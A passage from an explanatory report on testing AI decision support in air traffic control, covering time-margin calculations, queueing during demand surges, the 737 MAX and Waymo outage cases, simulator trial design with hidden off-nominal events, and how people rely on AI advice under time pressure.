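Beginning with one event per record also helps. NASA recommends short tests with a clear objective before more complex ones, since a long test that mixes normal and abnormal behaviour is hard to interpret when it fails. If the controller misses the lost connection during a phone call, the designers won't know whether she would have noticed it without the call.

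### What a reviewer should ask for

The rules for AI in aviation are still developing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its AI concept paper in March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. EASA later responded to the EU's AI Act with a notice, NPA 2025-07, that proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers human factors and prepares for human-AI teaming, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

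Stroeve and colleagues quote four objectives from EASA's guidance and show how the ISA team adapted them. One is for the system to spot a poor strategy in complex situations under normal operations and propose a better one. Another is for it to tolerate its users' errors. Designers therefore need to cover both correct use and user error, but neither objective specifies which events to test.

A reviewer should check whether an objective changes before it is tested in a trial. The ISA team turned tolerance of errors into a requirement that ISA adjust to the controller's manual inputs. All the controllers agreed that ISA adapted to their decisions. But adapting to a sound decision is different from coping with a mistake, so the reviewer should ask for a scenario in which the controller makes a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong strip.

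Staff of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission use *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) to review applicants for construction permits and operating licences. It covers the applicant's whole human factors programme, so a good demonstration of a finished control room would not be enough.

For a system like ISA, a reviewer could reasonably ask for the full list of scenarios, including the rejected ones, and for individual ratings as well as averages. For each assumption in the nominal scenario, the designers should either write a scenario that contradicts it or give a reason for not doing so. At least one scenario should have the AI giving bad advice while everything else works. The reviewer should also check that the designers wrote the pass criteria before they saw any results.

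### When to stop

Teams often stop when a session produces nothing new. An empty session mostly shows that those people have run out of ideas using that method in the time they had. In *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups with little time for discussion mainly listed common failures from routine practice. In a study by Rangel and colleagues, physicists cut their list to 37 failures after a consensus meeting, then read the literature, found concerns they had missed, and ended up with 63.

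Shebl and colleagues compared the hospital teams' finished lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine of the incidents were of kinds neither team had listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports. A HAZOP would probably have caught the omissions, because "no" is usually its first guideword.

When two teams list failures separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many failures both have missed. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. With 50 failures on each list and 17 in common, the estimated total is 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147. The teams found 83 different failures between them, which leaves about 64 that neither found. The estimate assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Obvious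 failures tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. If the teams word the same failure differently and the match is missed, the estimate is too high. A team that stopped at 50 because it had run out of ideas would, by this estimate, have found only about a third of the failures.

A better time to stop is when the team has covered something it can count, such as every assumption in the nominal scenario and every point where information passes between the controller and ISA. Even so, NASA warns that covering every transition in a model of the software can still miss problems, and recommends also covering known patterns of failure. One such pattern is to do something, undo it and then undo it again. Testing this pattern on a NASA messaging system revealed that a single message could arrive twice. A similar scenario for ISA is that the controller rejects a new order, accepts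 it and rejects it again within a few seconds.

After that, the team could give the nominal scenario to a second group that has not seen the list. If that group finds nothing that would change the design, the team can reasonably stop. If the budget runs out first, the team should record that and list what remains. The team should reopen the list when the design, the traffic or the procedures change. For example, if the tower replaced its strip display, the team would need a new record for the lost connection, because the cues would be different.

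## Checking scenarios against time limits and simultaneous demands

According to the record for the lost connection, the controller has about 50 seconds to realise that her strips are out of date. Experts could discuss that scenario for half an hour and agree that she would notice, without asking whether she would notice in time.

Talking through a scenario removes the time pressure. If the facilitator announces that BAW has sped up, a controller at the table can pause to ask what the radar shows and change her mind twice. A real aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers a nautical mile every 26 seconds. She also knows which event matters, because the facilitator has just named it. In the tower, the same change would be one of a dozen things on the screen and the radio, most of them harmless. The facilitator also waits for her answer before introducing the next event, but in the tower a phone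 can ring while a flight strip is still blinking.

The lack of time pressure is sometimes deliberate, as when Dekker and Woods set no hard time limit for their controllers. But when a group finds a good response while talking around a table, that doesn't show whether a busy person could find it in 20 seconds.

### The time margin

The time margin is the time available to prevent harm minus the time the team needs to detect, understand, decide and act. Both times start when the event happens, even if nobody has noticed it yet. The time available ends at the last moment someone could prevent the harm.

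In the nominal scenario, KLM waits beside the runway until the controller speaks, so a slow response does little harm. Suppose instead that she has already told KLM's crew to line up on the runway once RYR has landed in front of them. If BAW then speeds up, she has a real deadline of 40 seconds to stop KLM before it enters the runway.

The table compares two versions. In the first, the controller is attentive and has nothing else to do. In the second, an earlier arrival has just gone around, and when ISA changes the strips she still needs 20 seconds to finish talking to that aircraft's crew and to phone the approach controller. All the times are invented, and those in the first version match the nominal scenario.

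| Stage | Attentive | Also handling a go-around |
|---|---|---|
| BAW speeds up and ISA changes the strips | 7 s | 7 s |
| The controller finishes with the go-around | 0 s | 20 s |
| She notices the new order and checks it | 7 s | 12 s |
| She waits for a free radio channel | 0 s | 4 s |
| She tells KLM to wait and hears the crew confirm | 8 s | 8 s |
| **Time needed** | **22 s** | **51 s** |
| **Time available** | **40 s** | **40 s** |
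| **Time margin** | **18 s** | **−11 s** |

The check takes longer in the busy version because the strip stopped blinking ten seconds before she looked at it.

A margin of −11 seconds means that KLM is on the runway when BAW arrives. BAW has to go around, which avoids a collision but gives the controller another go-around to handle, so one missed deadline can make the next one harder to meet.

Designers can also use the calculation to compare remedies. ISA takes only one second to calculate, so faster software would barely help. If the magenta box stayed on the strip until she acknowledged it, her check might take seven seconds instead of 12, but the margin would still be −6 seconds. A better remedy might be a rule against telling a departure to line up in advance when the gap behind it is short. KLM would then stay where it was until she spoke to it, though each departure would take a few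 seconds longer.

### When requests arrive together

The go-around used up the margin because one person had two jobs at once. A whole staff, such as the remote office workers who help driverless taxis, can run out of time in the same way.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten remote assistants take 30 seconds over each request, so together they clear 20 a minute. If eight requests arrive each minute, the assistants are busy 40% of the time and almost nobody waits. If 50 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes 300 requests are waiting, and the last one waits 15 minutes for the assistants to clear the others.

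Even if the rate then drops back to eight a minute, the assistants can reduce the queue by only 12 a minute, so they need another 25 minutes to catch up. The table shows what happens to the same ten-minute surge when the company adds staff or changes the cars so they ask less often.

| Change | Requests per minute | Cleared per minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Wait for the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
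| None | 50 | 20 | 300 | 15 min |
| Twice as many assistants | 50 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 min |
| Half as many requests | 25 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 min |
| Both | 25 | 40 | None, or very few | Little or none |

Waits also appear before the staff reach their limit, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. A manager who checked only capacity would miss these waits. Call centres estimate them with a standard formula, Erlang C, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. With eight requests a minute, fewer than one in 100 would have to wait. With 19 a minute, still just below capacity, about four in five would wait, and the average delay would settle at around 50 seconds.

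In the tower, the controller is the only person answering. If someone closed the runway for a few minutes to remove debris, ISA might reorder six aircraft at once. At seven seconds a strip, she would need 42 seconds to check all six, but every strip would stop blinking after ten seconds.

### The 737 MAX and the missing alerts

Boeing asked what would happen if MCAS, an automatic function on the 737 MAX, moved the aircraft's nose down when it shouldn't. MCAS could activate if either the left or the right sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation board, the NTSB, describes how Boeing examined this failure and what the company left out.

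Boeing had pilots assess the failure in an engineering flight simulator. Engineers produced it by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. The engineers didn't simulate a faulty sensor because, Boeing told the NTSB, it wanted to know how pilots would respond whatever the cause.

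But a faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Neither the simulator sessions nor the safety assessment that the investigators reviewed included these warnings. Boeing had considered the unwanted nose-down movement, but not the other effects that the same fault would have at the same time.

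Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the column and follow memorised procedures. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed this. It assumed that pilots would act immediately after a failure, so the extra force would not last long. In a time margin calculation, this assumption would make the time to detect, understand and decide almost zero. Boeing rated the failure "major", the second-lowest of four levels, and the rating determined how strict the safety requirements were.

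In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the aircraft took off, and once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected it, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later in the flight it did this more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

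A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several nose-down movements before the captain turned off the electric trim with its cutout switches. The problem returned when he switched it back on, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, flew on and landed safely.

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had a much larger sensor error. They also appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data from about 32 seconds before the crash suggest that the electric trim was on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

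The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It worked from preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that training, experience and system design also affect what pilots do, so its report doesn't establish how much of the delay came from the alerts. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight survived the fault, but they also dealt with several movements before using the switches, so their flight doesn't support the assumption of an immediate response.

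The analysis still had a clear gap, because one sensor caused all the extra alerts, without a second failure or unusually bad luck. The investigators therefore asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

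Designers can guard against this by starting each what-if scenario from a cause and listing all its effects. For ISA, "the order on the strips is out of date" is an effect. If a radar failure caused it, the approach controller may also lose her display, and the phone will probably ring.

### Waymo and the dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the power cut, Waymo explains that it introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution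 early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

The missing condition was a large fleet encountering dark traffic signals all over the city for hours. According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), some signals failed as early as noon, and at first the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions until an assistant answered. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

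According to the filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that not all the stops were at dark signals, since congestion and other drivers could also cause them.

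*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a second queue, on Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response.

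The queue calculation can't be repeated with real figures. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, but that figure dates from two months after the power cut. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies in a Senate inquiry disclosed how often their assistants intervene.

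A rough check suggests that average demand doesn't explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a confirmation, and the requests had been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., there would have been about 11 a minute. Seventy assistants could have cleared 140 a minute if each request took 30 seconds, a figure assumed here for illustration. The requests probably came in bursts, as Waymo's reference to a "concentrated spike" suggests, or took much longer than usual to answer in gridlocked streets.

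The cars could also make the queue worse. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. It warned that this may be difficult if cars and assistants treat each vehicle as independent. In that case, a street could stay blocked even if an assistant answered every request correctly.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a competing explanation for the delays, reporting that mobile phone service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this and attributes the delays to the number of requests. Both could be true, since one power cut can increase requests and disable the network that carries them.

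The people running the service also had a time margin, and they suspended the service about 55 minutes after the surge began. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company didn't immediately cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

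Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help its staff notice a surge sooner. It can also mark a whole region as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. Reducing requests makes sense, because extra assistants would have to be available during the power cut. However, a person or a system must now recognise the power cut and mark the right area, so the designers need a what-if scenario for that step too.

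Regulators have not yet published a comparable explanation of the stoppages, so the explanation of the cause still comes mainly from Waymo. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. These limits would apply directly to the hotline problem, but they were not simply a reaction to it, since the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that consultation on the rules began in April 2025. The announcement mentions no time limit for answering the cars themselves. Baker (2026) proposed new rules for the utilities commission in *Track 1A Decision*, but its contents list has no section on the power cut.

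San Francisco wants the state to require companies to test their emergency plans with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. A tabletop exercise could repeat the original mistake if the facilitator presents one stranded car and waits for an answer. Keeping a clock running and giving participants new requests faster than they can handle them would reveal more.

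### Simulating the timing before there is a prototype

A computer simulation can explore a surge like this before anyone builds the system. It needs a list of steps, a range of durations for each, and rules for who does what and which job comes first. The program tracks simulated time and starts a step only when the person or machine it needs is free. Designers run it thousands of times with different durations and arrival times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and count how often the team misses its deadline.

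Suppose, for example, that the go-around occupies the controller for 30 seconds in total, that ISA can change the strips at any moment during that time, and that the other times stay as they were in the table. If she has ten seconds or less of work left when the strips change, she sees the blinking and stops KLM with at least four seconds to spare. If she has more than ten seconds left, the blinking has stopped by the time she looks, her check takes longer, and she is always too late. She therefore misses the deadline in two-thirds of cases.

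This result depends heavily on the ten-second limit for the blinking, which looked like a minor display setting. If the strip blinked until she acknowledged the change, she would miss the deadline in about 53% of cases. That rate is lower but still far too high, so the designers would also have to look for other changes.

A person can do this calculation on paper when only one time varies. A program becomes necessary when the time for every step varies and the same controller must handle several aircraft, phone calls and changes of order at once. The program can also test decisions about staffing and alerts. Suppose an alert lets managers in the invented remote-assistance office cut the surge from 50 requests a minute to 15. If they act after three minutes, 90 requests are waiting and the assistants need 18 minutes to clear them. If they act after ten minutes, clearing the backlog takes an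 hour.

The model of the person is usually the weakest part of such a simulation. A simulated controller performs the next step on the list in the time the designers assigned, whereas a real controller might speed up, drop a task, ask a colleague for help or do two things badly at once. Stress can also slow several steps together. If the program draws each duration independently, a slow check will often be paired with a quick radio call, so very long totals will seem rarer than they are.

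Running a simulation more times does not correct a wrong assumption in it. If designers had simulated the 737 MAX failure with pilots who always acted at once, every run would have shown a timely response. Experiments on how people use AI advice under time pressure, and simulator trials in which the event comes as a surprise, can replace some of the guesses about how people respond.

Until they have such data, designers can calculate the most time the human steps can take. In the ISA example, the sensors and software take seven seconds and the call to KLM takes eight, which leaves 25 of the 40 available seconds for the controller to finish what she is doing, notice the change, check it and find a free radio channel. The designers can then ask several controllers how long a go-around usually keeps them from looking at the strips. If most of them answer "about half a minute", the design fails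 the check, however quickly she reads a strip.

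## Running what-if scenarios with people in a simulator

The timing checks for ISA depend on guesses, such as that a controller takes seven seconds to notice and check a new order. A human-in-the-loop simulation, in which controllers work with ISA or a prototype of it, can replace some of those guesses with measurements. But if the designers invite a controller to help them test what happens when the strips fail, she will watch the strips, and the trial will show only how quickly she reacts to a failure she expects.

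Foyle and Hooey developed a method for hiding off-nominal events among ordinary trials and used it in two studies of pilots taxiing at simulated airports.

### Two mistakes in planning a trial

Routine unexpected events can occur throughout a participant's trials, but system failures may need to wait until the last one. A pilot who has just seen a system fail may trust it less for the rest of the day, which would contaminate the normal data. Controllers amend clearances on any working day, and an amended clearance hardly affects how a pilot handles the next trial. One engineer feared contamination from any unexpected event and would allow one only on each participant's last trial, but under that rule a team can test only one event per person.

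The designers of the two alerting systems made the opposite mistake. They left out trials without an alert because they thought these wasted simulator time, so participants could just wait for the next alert. Designers on other projects will be tempted to do the same. SafeOPS's *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* describes a simulation study of an AI that helps tower controllers handle go-arounds, and in such a study any run without a go-around could look like a waste.

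### From a concern to an event

Foyle and Hooey look for problems in four classes of interaction: unexpected changes in the environment or operation, interactions with other people, interactions with other equipment, and failures of the system under test. In focus groups, experts and future users list examples in each class and rate how critical each example is.

The researchers then work out which psychological problem the critical examples share. Several of the taxiing examples involved complacency, in which people stop checking a system because it is usually right. One well-chosen event can test for complacency, so the researchers don't have to stage every example. For ISA, an outdated strip, an aircraft without a strip and a badly calculated order all raise the concern that the controller will rely on the strips and stop checking the radar and the window. To test for this, the designers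 need to record where she looks as well as whether KLM stays off the runway.

Next, the researchers rate each event's disruptiveness as low, moderate or high. They consider how far it would change the participant's task during the trial and how far it would affect later trials, for example by reducing trust. Foyle and Hooey give one taxiing example for each class:

| Class | Event | Concern | Disruptiveness |
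|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or operation | Red stop lights come on across the taxiway | The pilot's attention is stuck on a display | Moderate |
| Other people | The controller's clearance leads to the wrong concourse | Complacency, and shallow processing of the message | Low |
| Other equipment | An aircraft that ground surveillance missed, and the map doesn't show, crosses the pilot's path | Complacency and misplaced trust | Moderate |
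| System under test | The captain's head-up display shows a route that contradicts the clearance and the map | The two pilots fail to compare displays | High |

The wrong clearance got a low rating because the controller always corrected it, and did so within 45 seconds if the pilots hadn't noticed the error. Pilots blamed the missing aircraft on the surveillance system and kept trusting the map. The faulty head-up display could have started an argument among the crew and made them distrust the display on every later trial.

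These ratings are predictions and can be wrong. The researchers ran the missing-aircraft event late because they expected it to reduce trust in the map, but in a later paper they rated it only moderate. Trying an event on two or three people before the main study would be an easy way to check its rating.

### Why most trials stay normal

Foyle and Hooey recommend that 80 to 90% of trials be nominal, or uneventful. After many such trials, participants expect the system to work and divide their attention as they would on an ordinary day. If something failed in every other trial, they would start looking for failures, as if they were helping to debug the system.

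The normal trials also provide a baseline. If a controller performs as usual in the minutes before an event, the researchers can attribute what follows to the event rather than to boredom or a bad start. They can also measure how much the event disrupts performance. In Foyle and Hooey's example, a patch of fog slows a taxiing pilot from 15 knots to 12, a drop of 20%.

Normal trials should still vary. In the taxiing studies, they included route changes and instructions to wait at an intersection. For ISA, they should include plenty of ordinary reordering. The researchers put off-nominal events in separate trials so that they would not affect the normal measurements.

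Experimenters also have to decide which events to show participants in training. Foyle and Hooey showed pilots the stop lights, because such lights are not standard and a pilot who had never seen them might not know to brake. They didn't show them an aircraft cutting across their path, because anyone would brake for that, and after a few such encounters pilots would be looking for intruding aircraft as they taxied.

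A 20-trial plan for ISA could look like this:

| Trial | Event | Disruptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | None | – |
| 6 | KLM's crew is slow to start its take-off | Low |
| 7–12 | None | – |
| 13 | A flying-school aircraft appears on radar without a strip | Moderate |
| 14–19 | None | – |
| 20 | The connection to the strips drops without warning | High |

Seventeen of the 20 trials are normal. The lost connection comes last because a controller who has once relied on outdated strips will probably be suspicious of them from then on, which would spoil any later trials. The designers should vary when the two earlier events occur for different controllers, so that nobody can learn the schedule from a colleague.

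If each trial takes 15 minutes, the plan needs five hours per controller, not counting training or breaks. It also allows only one severe surprise per controller. A team that wants to test both a lost connection and a bad order from ISA has to recruit more controllers or give each event to only half of them.

### What the taxiing trials found

Hooey, Foyle and Andre (2000), in *Integration of Cockpit Displays for Surface Operations*, put 18 airline crews through 14 trials each in a NASA simulator of Chicago O'Hare airport in low visibility. The normal trials alone gave little reason to worry about the new map and head-up display. In those trials, crews taxied about 16% faster with the new displays than with current equipment. They took a wrong turn or missed one in 22% of trials with current equipment and in none with the new displays.

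In the off-nominal trials, however, when an aircraft was missing from the map, pilots began to brake closer to the crossing point than when they had no map at all, and they braked about 16% more sharply. Hooey and colleagues concluded that pilots had used the map to decide where to look outside. All the crews had first met a crossing aircraft without the map, which should have made them quicker the second time. They therefore suspect that the delay would be longer in real operations.

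The wrong clearance exposed a problem with sending taxi clearances as text while crews are still approaching the runway. In the group that received them this way, all but one crew missed the error. Yet 63% of the pilots said they would prefer to get the clearance in the air if it came early enough. These crews may have missed the error because they were busy with the approach, or because they no longer had to hear the clearance, write it down and read it back. The other group differed in both respects, so the trial can't separate the two explanations.

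The faulty head-up display appeared at the last turn of the last trial. Seven crews stayed on the correct route, five left it but stopped at once, and six carried on until the controller had to give them a new route. In all seven successful crews, the first officer was reading directions from the map aloud. Some captains in the last group ignored what their first officers told them. Pilots jokingly called the displayed route the "yellow-brick road". These results give a designer a count of failures and also suggest a remedy, a procedure for comparing the displays.

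Only nine of the 14 trials (64%) were normal, well below the 80 to 90% that Foyle and Hooey later recommended. The crews therefore had more reason to expect trouble than they would have had with the recommended share of normal trials, but many still missed it.

The stop lights come from a different experiment, *HUD Symbology for Surface Operations* (Foyle, Hooey and colleagues, 2002), which tested 27 pilots on 21 trials with three versions of a head-up display. One gave steering commands, which the pilot followed by keeping two circles lined up. Another drew the route onto the view of the taxiway, and the third combined the two. Pilots reacted most slowly to both the stop lights and a crossing aircraft when they had only the steering commands, perhaps because the circles absorbed their attention. The difference was clearer in comparison with the drawn route than with the combined display.

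Foyle and colleagues measured how long pilots took to slow down, not what share of them missed the event, so a failure rate can't be calculated from their results. They also excluded three pilots from this analysis because the crossing aircraft didn't arrive as planned. The software adjusted that aircraft's speed to meet the pilot's, but it couldn't allow for everything a pilot might do. The same problem will arise with ISA. If the connection is meant to drop just as BAW speeds up, a controller who has already sent KLM on its way will never face the intended choice.

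### How little a clean result proves

Suppose all 16 controllers in the ISA trial notice the lost connection in time. If the true failure rate among controllers is *p*, the chance that 16 independent participants all succeed is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.17. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%, or about one controller in six.

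More participants help, but slowly:

| Participants, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 16 fails, the upper bound rises to about 26%. The calculation also assumes the participants are typical of the controllers who will use ISA, but volunteers may be keener on new technology than most.

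Comparing two designs is even harder. Suppose eight controllers use a strip that blinks for ten seconds and two miss the final event, while eight others use a strip that doesn't blink and five miss it. This is only weak evidence for blinking. If seven of the 16 controllers would have missed the event with either design, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. Foyle and Hooey acknowledge that data from a final trial often can't support comparisons between designs, because each person supplies only one data point.

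The trial is much better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If a single controller clears KLM while looking at an outdated strip and can explain why she trusted it, the designers have a reason to change the display, whatever the exact failure rate. Repeating the event with the same controller would give the designers more data, but after the first time she would be prepared for it.

### Surprise and expectation

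Foyle and Hooey note that Wickens and Long also surprised pilots on the final trial of their 1995 study. Another aircraft was on the runway, which had been clear on every earlier trial.

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how expectation affects airline pilots' responses to abnormal events. The pilots generally responded well when events were presented as in their training. When similar events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more. A controller who has practised the loss of ISA at a scheduled time in every refresher course may therefore do worse when it happens without warning at work.

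Researchers can also pool many small studies to overcome the limits of a single study. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (2009) combines 35 studies of how pilots detected rare events, such as an aircraft on the runway, in realistic flight simulations. How often pilots missed the event depended strongly on whether they expected it, where it appeared, and whether they were flying with a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the path ahead.

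*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) compared a computer model of visual attention with pooled data of this kind. It attributes many accidents partly to unexpected events that were not eye-catching and lay outside the centre of a pilot's vision. A number that has stopped blinking on a strip while the controller looks out of the window fits that description well. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) also pooled studies to estimate the figures that such models need. Designers can use a model to compare more displays than they could test with people. However, these figures come from pilots, and a tower controller with an AI may behave differently.

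Surprise can also disrupt a response after someone has noticed the event. EASA says startled or surprised pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a startle response usually disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. The attentive controller in the invented timing example had a margin of only 18 seconds. A silent change on a strip is unlikely to startle her, but an unexpected go-around might, just when she also has to deal with KLM.

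Training can improve some of this. PsyPost reports on a study in which Landman and her colleagues trained 20 airline pilots to fly manoeuvres in an unfamiliar aircraft. When they were later surprised, pilots who had trained in a less predictable way used the throttle and airspeed more effectively. The study was small, but it supports varying the circumstances in which controllers practise ISA failures. The designers should also record how each participant trained, since a result from well-prepared controllers may not apply to another tower.

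### Recent trials of AI in aviation

HAIKU has built prototypes for simulations with licensed pilots and controllers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes three, two for the cockpit and one for the tower. One cockpit assistant directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter, and the other helps a crew choose another airport. The tower assistant, which comes from the same part of the project as ISA, carries out repetitive tasks for a controller who runs a tower remotely. The controller watches and steps in when something goes wrong, such as an aircraft failing to leave the runway. Because these off-nominal events are the main reason for having a controller, a trial without such events would show almost nothing about whether the arrangement works.

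CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a report for each of HAIKU's two rounds of validation. A second round lets a team fix problems found in the first, such as the missed arrows on ISA's strips. A wrong order from ISA, which Stroeve and colleagues found the trials had not included, would be an obvious choice for the final trial.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use "human in the loop" differently. In their trials the AI controls the simulated aircraft alone, and the people are instructors who grade it. The researchers, from the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, adapted NATS's course for new trainees. Each AI faces three 30-minute exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor writes a report on each run, and an assessor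 uses the reports to judge safety, planning, control technique and coordination with neighbouring sectors.

They tested two prototypes in January 2025. Hawk followed rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searched for the best set of flight paths. Both were unsatisfactory overall on safety. By August, a revised Hawk was satisfactory on everything except safety. In its reported safety assessment, Hawk never let two aircraft come too close, but the assessor counted one unsafe clearance and "six examples of failures to ensure separation". Keeping aircraft apart during the test isn't enough to meet the standard, which requires a controller to leave them safe even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes.

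Designers could grade the people in an ISA trial in the same way. For example, a controller may keep the KLM plane off the runway only because a phone call delayed her. An experienced instructor watching could see that she never noticed the lost connection, but someone grading from a log of aircraft positions would count the run as a success.

Several instructors should grade each run independently. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors score each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and some by an AI. The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings. That is far better than chance, but two instructors could still disagree about a particular run. The instructors were about as consistent when grading the AI as when grading the trainees.

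To check that their simulator had not changed the exercises, the researchers also replayed instructions from real training sessions and compared the resulting flight paths with the recorded ones. In each of the three exercises, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 500 feet vertically and half the required sideways separation of their recorded paths, and the researchers examined the others by hand. ISA's designers need a similar check, because a simulated BAW that slows down too readily could remove the conflict they want to test.

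The NATS framework tests the AI thoroughly as a component, but it leaves out communication and human factors, and no controller works with the AI during the runs. It therefore could not reveal a mismatch like the one in the low-fuel emergency. A team would need to pass both this kind of test and simulator trials with people.

### What a simulator leaves out

A controller in a simulator knows that nobody can die. In the taxiing study, a pilot who missed the stop lights faced no consequence and didn't find out. A controller might take a risk with a simulated KLM flight that she would never take with passengers on board. She might also be more careful than usual because five researchers are watching her.

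Simulator time is expensive, so designers tend to keep participants busy throughout a session. Real shifts include long periods when almost nothing happens, and a person supervising an AI may be most likely to stop paying attention then. Participants also tend to be well rested and to take part during the day. Designers can reduce both problems by including a quiet hour before the final event and running some sessions at the end of a night shift, though each session then yields fewer measurements.

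Months of growing reliance are harder to reproduce. The 17 normal trials in the ISA plan last four and a quarter hours in total, which a controller who used ISA for four hours a day would pass on her second day. Even the rarest event in the plan comes after only 19 trials, and every participant knows that studies like this usually include faults. After a year without a fault, a controller may check ISA far less often than anyone did in the trial. But she will also know the display much better, so she may notice some faults sooner than a newcomer would.

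The airport could test this by keeping one of the surprise events out of the original study. Some months after ISA enters service, an instructor could add the event without warning to a controller's routine simulator refresher session and compare the controller's response with those of the first participants.

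## How people use AI advice when time is short or the advice is wrong

A simulator trial yields few observations of the moments that matter most, but experiments on simpler tasks yield many more because each participant can judge ten or twenty cases. These experiments are particularly useful for studying time pressure and wrong advice, which are hard to explore on paper. A design team can write "the controller is in a hurry" or "ISA's order is wrong" into a scenario, but nobody can work out from the text whether hurrying will make her rely on ISA more or less, or how often she will catch the error.

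### Advice against a deadline

Someone facing a deadline may accept the AI's answer without taking the time to check it, or may ignore the answer because reading it takes time.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers used a working AI, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

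They measured reliance by dividing the distance a participant's answer moved between the two rounds by that distance plus the remaining distance to the AI's answer. Someone who answers 20%, sees the AI's answer of 40% and changes to 30% scores 0.5. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means copying the AI. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

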